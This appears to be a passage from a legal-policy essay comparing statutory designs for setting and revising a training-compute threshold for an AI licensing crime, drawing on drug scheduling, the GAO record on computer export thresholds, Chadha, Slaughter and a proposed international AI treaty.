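The fewer choices a statute leaves the Secretary, the less a developer can challenge in a threshold order at trial, and the stronger the argument that Congress itself defined the crime. Lawmakers have used most of the designs below for tariffs, taxes, drugs or exports, though apparently never for a crime based on training compute.

### A floor and a ceiling

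Congress could keep 10^26 as the starting number and let the Secretary move it between 10^24 and 10^27. Similarly, the President could change the tariff rate in *Hampton* by no more than half. The 10^24 floor would answer the complaint that Draft A, which lets the Secretary change the number "as appropriate", would allow a threshold of 10^18.

A range as narrow as the one in *Hampton* would be useless here. The Secretary could lower the threshold from 10^26 only to 5 × 10^25, and if the yearly efficiency factor g is 3, better algorithms would make that full reduction necessary in less than eight months. A floor of 10^24 would last about 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6. After that, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold further. Congress therefore has to guess g when it sets the floor, with less information than the agency will have later.

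The floor is still worth having because it protects people who would never check the Federal Register. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, so a hospital that spends less than that on a run could ignore threshold orders. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 1047 had the opposite problem, because its floor was in dollars and would have exempted larger and larger runs as prices fell.

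A ceiling would prevent a Secretary who dislikes the law from raising the threshold to 10^30 and in effect abolishing the crime. No developer would object to such an increase, and other people would struggle to show the personal injury needed to sue. But a ceiling of 10^27 might not help much, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations. If Congress mainly wants to keep the crime in effect, it could set the ceiling at 10^26 and enact any further increase itself.

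### A formula tied to an efficiency index

A formula could take the decision away from the Secretary almost entirely. Let E be an index of algorithmic efficiency that starts at 1 on the day the statute passes. The threshold would then be

threshold = 10^26 / E

When E reaches 4, developers can get a given capability with a quarter of the compute, and the threshold falls to 2.5 × 10^25. Federal income tax works similarly. Congress wrote the tax brackets, and each year the government adjusts them for consumer prices, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures.

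Congress could also use a cruder formula that needs no index and halve the threshold every nine months, which would bring it to 6.25 × 10^24 after three years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months. Nobody could manipulate the schedule, and every developer would know the threshold years ahead. But if g turned out to be 6, the threshold after three years would be more than 13 times too high, and only Congress could fix it.

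Someone has to compute even a self-correcting index, and Congress can't give the job to its own staff. In 1985 it passed a law that cut spending automatically when the deficit was too large, and it had the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), calculate the cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional because an official whom Congress could remove was carrying out a law. An executive agency would therefore have to compute the AI index, or at least review and adopt a private group's figures, as the FCC does with its phone charges.

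Whoever chooses the method for calculating the yearly factor still has a lot of power. Ho and colleagues got a factor of 4 from the Llama 2 models and 20 from the Llama 3.1 models. After one year, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^25 with the first factor and 5 × 10^24 with the second. If the agency can choose between them, it still has discretion under the formula, but fewer people will notice. To prevent this, Congress would have to write the method into the statute, but methods also go out of date.

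Developers could also manipulate the inputs. Suppose a company needs 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match a capability that used to take 10^26, but reports 5 × 10^25, perhaps by including abandoned experiments. The index is then 2 instead of 4, and the threshold is twice as high as it should be. Training a model to do well on the tests in the index would have the opposite effect, raising the index and lowering the threshold. A large company that already had a licence might not mind that, since a lower threshold would burden its smaller rivals. *Legal Considerations* raises this problem about compute thresholds in general and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

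US export officials have already used a published ranking to set a computing threshold. In 2006 they relied partly on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which two universities compiled from questionnaires. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) objects that manufacturers reported their own figures and that officials couldn't document how they had checked them. The Commerce Department replied that entrants had to submit test results and accept random verification, and that a manufacturer caught exaggerating would lose sales. That reply is fair for a list companies want to do well on, but it would be less reassuring for an index that decides whether their next training run is legal.

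Congress could reduce these problems by requiring audited compute figures and tests that developers haven't seen, and by limiting how far the threshold can move in a year. It should also require the agency to publish the threshold on a fixed date, because developers can't reasonably be expected to calculate the limit for criminal liability from 1,324 benchmark scores.

### Orders that lapse

Temporary drug scheduling is the obvious model for an order with an expiry date. A time limit reduces the harm from a bad order and makes the agency or Congress reconsider the question.

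When a temporary order on a drug lapses, the drug becomes legal again, which makes sense if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. But a compute threshold would return to a number that was already out of date when the order began. Suppose the Secretary lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations for two years. At g = 3, the capability that took 10^25 operations at the start takes about 1.1 × 10^24 by the end. The threshold should then fall ninefold to keep up, but it rises tenfold when the order lapses. Developers would also know the expiry date in advance and could schedule their largest runs for the following week.

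The Secretary could be allowed to renew an order after making fresh findings from new tests. That avoids the jump, but the agency may review the evidence less carefully after several renewals. Alternatively, the order could lapse unless Congress adopts its threshold, which is closer to what happened with fentanyl. The fentanyl deadlines did get Congress to vote, but for years it voted only to extend them.

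The statute should also specify whether prosecutors can charge someone after the lapse for a run that broke the order while it was in force. If they can't, a developer charged in the last few months would have a strong reason to delay the trial.

### Fines for the agency's number and prison for the statute's

Congress could reserve prison for unlicensed training above 10^26 and impose only a civil penalty for training above a lower threshold that the agency sets. Workplace safety law divides penalties in a similar way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes detailed standards, and an employer who breaks one normally pays a civil penalty. Congress limited prison to a few cases, mainly wilful violations that kill a worker.

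This design mostly avoids the question *Touby* left open about criminal delegations, though the agency would still need an intelligible principle. It is also more lenient toward a start-up that misses an order or misreads the counting rule.

A rich company might treat a civil penalty as a cost of doing business. Suppose a developer with 29,000 chips performs 10^24 operations a day for 80 days. If the agency sets the threshold at 3 × 10^25, the developer reaches it on day 30 and continues for another 50 days. At $1 million a day, the maximum for most violations under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty would be $50 million on a run that costs about $112 million in chip time. If the model is worth billions, the company will pay. A penalty based on a percentage of worldwide revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, would be harder to absorb. The government might have to collect it in court, because the Supreme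 Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury.

Over time, the criminal half would also come to threaten only developers with inefficient methods. Congress could address this by making it a crime to continue a run after the agency serves the developer with an order to stop, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergencies. Crossing the agency's threshold would then expose a developer to a fine, and prison would follow only if the developer defied an order addressed to it by name.

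### Approval by the legislature

Britain lets ministers propose changes to its drug crimes and makes Parliament vote on them. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the Home Secretary must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts. Both the House of Commons and the House of Lords must then approve a draft of the order making the change. In 2023 Parliament approved an order banning possession of nitrous oxide (laughing gas), although the council had advised against bringing the gas under the Act.

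Britain has had a faster route since 2011. A minister can put a suspected drug under temporary control at once, for up to a year, but the order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it.

Under the British procedure, an agency would do the technical work on a compute threshold and elected politicians would vote on the result. The vote is a limited check because members can accept or reject a draft order but can't amend it. A member who wanted a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have to choose between the government's 3 × 10^25 and no change. Parliament also almost never rejects such orders. Still, its members have to take public responsibility for the new crime, which is much of what Justice Gorsuch wants from Congress.

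Congress can't copy this procedure exactly, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a similar "legislative veto". The statute let either house of Congress cancel an immigration judge's decision to suspend a deportation. In 1975 the House of Representatives did this to Jagdish Chadha, a student who had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. This changed Chadha's legal rights, which the Constitution allows Congress to do only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

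By the time of *Chadha*, Congress and Presidents had agreed to nearly 300 legislative vetoes over about 50 years, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about firing the heads of independent agencies. The Court held in *Chadha* that the device's popularity only made closer review more necessary. A vote of both houses without the President isn't enough either, so the British system would be unconstitutional in the United States even though two chambers take part.

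Congress has two lawful substitutes. It could provide that no threshold order takes effect until both houses pass a joint resolution approving it and the President signs. Congress would then have enacted the new number itself, so the nondelegation objection would no longer apply. Or it could let orders take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution disapproving them, as the Congressional Review Act of 1996 already does for most regulations. But the President can veto the resolution and will usually want to, since the agency works for him. Congress has used the Act mostly just after a change of President, to cancel the previous administration's rules.

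If Congress canceled a threshold order under that Act, the agency couldn't issue another in "substantially the same" form without a new law. Lawyers could then argue about whether a threshold of 4 × 10^25 is substantially the same as one of 3 × 10^25, so a compute statute would need its own rule for how different a new threshold must be.

Requiring Congress to approve an order before it takes effect limits the agency much more, but it delays the order. A special procedure could require a vote within 60 days and prevent a minority of senators from blocking it. In 60 days, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 17% at g = 3 and about 25% at g = 6, so a delay of that length does little harm. The main risk is that Congress votes no, or that one house changes its own rules and doesn't vote at all.

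In his concurrence in *Slaughter*, Gorsuch described a related problem that he called a "ratchet effect". Congress can give away a power by a simple majority, but if the President wants to keep it, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto to get it back. A threshold statute with no end date would have this problem. If most members of a later Congress thought the Secretary was abusing the power and voted to remove it, the President could still block them with a veto.

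### Notice to Congress and the computer export thresholds

Instead of requiring approval for each change, Congress could require the agency to explain the change to lawmakers. Congress tried this with computers, and the results were poor.

Exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines were useful for designing weapons. The threshold was a speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the executive branch repeatedly had to raise it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. On average, the threshold grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, not far from some estimates of g.

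In 1996 the executive branch stopped requiring licences for most sales to civilian buyers and left exporters to work out whether a customer was military. The next year, companies shipped several high-performance computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a summary of a GAO report. GAO's *Export Controls* from September 1998 describes the government records it received on exports above 2,000 MTOPS as incomplete.

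Congress responded in November 1997 with a reporting requirement. Before changing the threshold for sensitive countries, the President had to send Congress a justification that did at least three things:

1. address how far foreign countries already offered computers between the old threshold and the new one;
2. address all the military uses of such computers;
3. assess how those uses would affect national security.

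GAO then reviewed the justifications.

| Date of change | New threshold | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS, effective immediately | Not adequately justified |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Left out some military uses and the effect on security |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Met none of the three requirements adequately |
| February 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a new measure | Did not fully address any of the three |

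The 2002 change began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. In his report to Congress, the President predicted that ten named companies would soon sell machines that had 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten in the spring of 2002. Only one, Unisys, was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to make one. Commerce officials said they hadn't done a formal study of foreign availability because industry had already made its case informally.

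The government also kept using MTOPS after its own officials had called the measure outdated. It switched to weighted teraflops in 2006, on the advice of an expert panel that GAO had recommended. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export, with extensive conditions, since the previous change in 2002. The President's report didn't mention that 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new threshold.

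The Defense Department had a reasonable excuse for some of the gaps. It told GAO that listing every military use of a computer was impractical because there were too many uses and the technology changed too fast. GAO answered that the executive branch had never asked Congress to relax the requirement. Both were probably right. The findings for a threshold order could raise the same problem. If the Secretary had to address "all" the dangerous uses of a model, a defendant could get almost any order thrown out by naming a use the Secretary had missed.

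In the export system, poorly justified reports had no legal consequence. GAO criticized one justification after another, but the threshold went up each time, and companies that could now sell more computers had no reason to sue. But if an order lowered a compute threshold, a defendant facing prison would scrutinize its justification. Congress should make the findings a condition of a valid order, as it did in drug law, so that a judge can act on what the auditors find. A duty to report would also be useful for orders that raise the threshold, since nobody is likely to challenge those in court.

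Industry's role would also depend on whether the order raised or lowered the threshold. Computer makers had asked for higher thresholds and supplied the evidence for them. AI developers would be the main opponents of a lower threshold, and they hold much of the evidence the agency would need.

### A separate body to set the number

Under *Touby*, one department may both set the number and prosecute people for exceeding it. Congress may still prefer to separate the jobs, for the same reason that it gave the health department a veto over permanent drug scheduling. For a compute threshold, Congress could let the Commerce Department propose a number and the Energy Department, which has weapons laboratories, block it. The Justice Department would only bring the cases. This arrangement would slow revisions somewhat, and the veto would add little if the Energy Department didn't do its own tests.

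Until recently, Congress could move a decision further from politics by giving it to an independent commission, whose members the President could remove only for good cause. The Supreme Court all but ended that option on June 29, 2026, in *Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service didn't fit his priorities. The Court held 6–3 that he had the power to fire them, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials.

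The reasoning applies to a threshold commission. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", and he counted writing binding rules as an example. A commission that changed the compute threshold in the example offence would be writing a binding rule, so the President could fire its members at will. In a separate case the same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve Board keep their protection against being fired at will, but that exception depends on the history of American central banks, which an AI commission does not share.

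*Slaughter* helps the government in one respect, because it mostly removes Justice Kavanaugh's worry about delegating power to agencies that answer to no elected official. But Justice Gorsuch thinks the Court should respond by enforcing the limits on delegation, because agencies can still write new regulatory crimes and "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand".

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out what Congress might still do. Congress can require Senate approval of the members, a quorum, and more than a bare majority to act. For example, it could create a five-seat commission with at most three members from one party and require four votes to change the threshold. The President's party couldn't then lower the threshold alone. But if the President fired the other two members and left their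 seats empty, as happened at the Federal Trade Commission, the remaining three couldn't change the threshold at all, and it would gradually become outdated. This rule therefore protects developers better than it protects the public.

Congress can also create a truly independent body if the body only gives advice. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, provided that they exercise no executive power. Such a commission could test models, publish an efficiency index and recommend a threshold. Congress could commit to voting on the recommendation within 60 days. If it passed and the President signed it, a threshold recommended by independent experts would become law through an act of Congress. The commission couldn't itself make the threshold binding, even through a formula, for much the same reason that the Comptroller General couldn't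 make spending cuts in *Bowsher*.

### A number set under a treaty

Training can move abroad, so governments might eventually agree on a threshold by treaty and have an international body revise it. A US court would then have to decide whether a foreign official can change the definition of an American crime.

Under a 1961 drug treaty, a United Nations commission can vote to add drugs to an international list, and member countries must then control them. The Controlled Substances Act says that if a drug treaty in force in October 1970 requires control, the Attorney General must put the drug in whichever schedule best meets the obligation. The Attorney General can skip the usual findings, and the health department can't veto the decision. A dealer breaks American law only after the DEA has issued its own order, not as soon as the commission votes.

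In 2018 the DEA put Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis, in schedule V because the treaty required control. The health department had advised that the active ingredient could come off the schedules if the treaty didn't require control. The DEA took the medicine off the schedules two years later.

Without a domestic step of this kind, a treaty body's later decisions may have no force in court. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) concerned the Montreal Protocol, a treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty banned methyl bromide, which strawberry and tomato growers use to kill pests in the soil, but let the member countries approve exemptions for critical uses. The members approved some exemptions for the United States, with conditions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the EPA had allowed more new methyl bromide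 than those conditions permitted.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the EPA. It held that the countries' later decisions were political commitments to be enforced by negotiation, not law that an American court could apply. If they were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body. The court thought that would raise serious constitutional problems, so it read the Clean Air Act to avoid them. The decision therefore doesn't settle what would happen if Congress expressly adopted a treaty body's future decisions.

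A draft AI treaty would raise that issue quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full text for MIRI. The institute thinks that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it. The draft has three compute thresholds:

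- Training above 10^24 operations is banned.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement is banned above 10^23.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring.

The main limit Scher and colleagues propose is a hundredth of the number in the example offence, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. They call their numbers best guesses and expect them to change. Ordinarily, a technical body would propose changes to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could change a threshold immediately. That change would last 30 days and would then need the council's approval, which either country could veto.

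Suppose Congress made it a crime to train above the treaty's limit, "as modified from time to time". The Director-General then cuts the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 while a company in Texas is halfway through a run of 8 × 10^23. A judge following *NRDC* would try hard to read the statute as meaning the original limit. If the words were too clear for that, the company would still have several good arguments. It had no warning. The Director-General's only stated guidance for an emergency cut is that inaction would pose a security risk. And after *Slaughter*, it is hard to see how someone the President can't fire unilaterally could write binding rules for Americans.

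Congress could avoid most of these problems by copying drug law. The statute would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue an order setting the threshold at the treaty's number, and the crime would refer only to that order. The Secretary would have almost nothing to decide. Congress could limit the duty to changes that the United States had voted for, so that an American official who answers to the President would have agreed to each one.

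If an American order needs 30 days' notice, it would still take effect only at about the time the Director-General's emergency cut to the threshold expired. To cover those 30 days, the government would need the power to serve stop orders on named developers. The ordinary threshold order would follow if the council approved the change.

Requiring the Secretary to adopt the council's number also leaves the President with a great deal of power. He would choose the American representative on the council, so he and the Chinese government could agree on a new number that the Secretary would have to write into criminal law. The government would argue that the President has his own constitutional authority over foreign affairs, which even Justice Gorsuch accepts as a reason for broader delegations. A developer would reply that a training run in Texas is not a matter of foreign affairs. If the developer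 lost, a floor in the American statute would still limit how low the threshold could go, but the United States might break the treaty whenever the council chose a number below that floor.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. The draft would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. If the limits on research worked, an agency would have to change the threshold far less often. But Congress would need to define a second crime, and "research that advances toward superintelligence" is much harder to measure than training compute.
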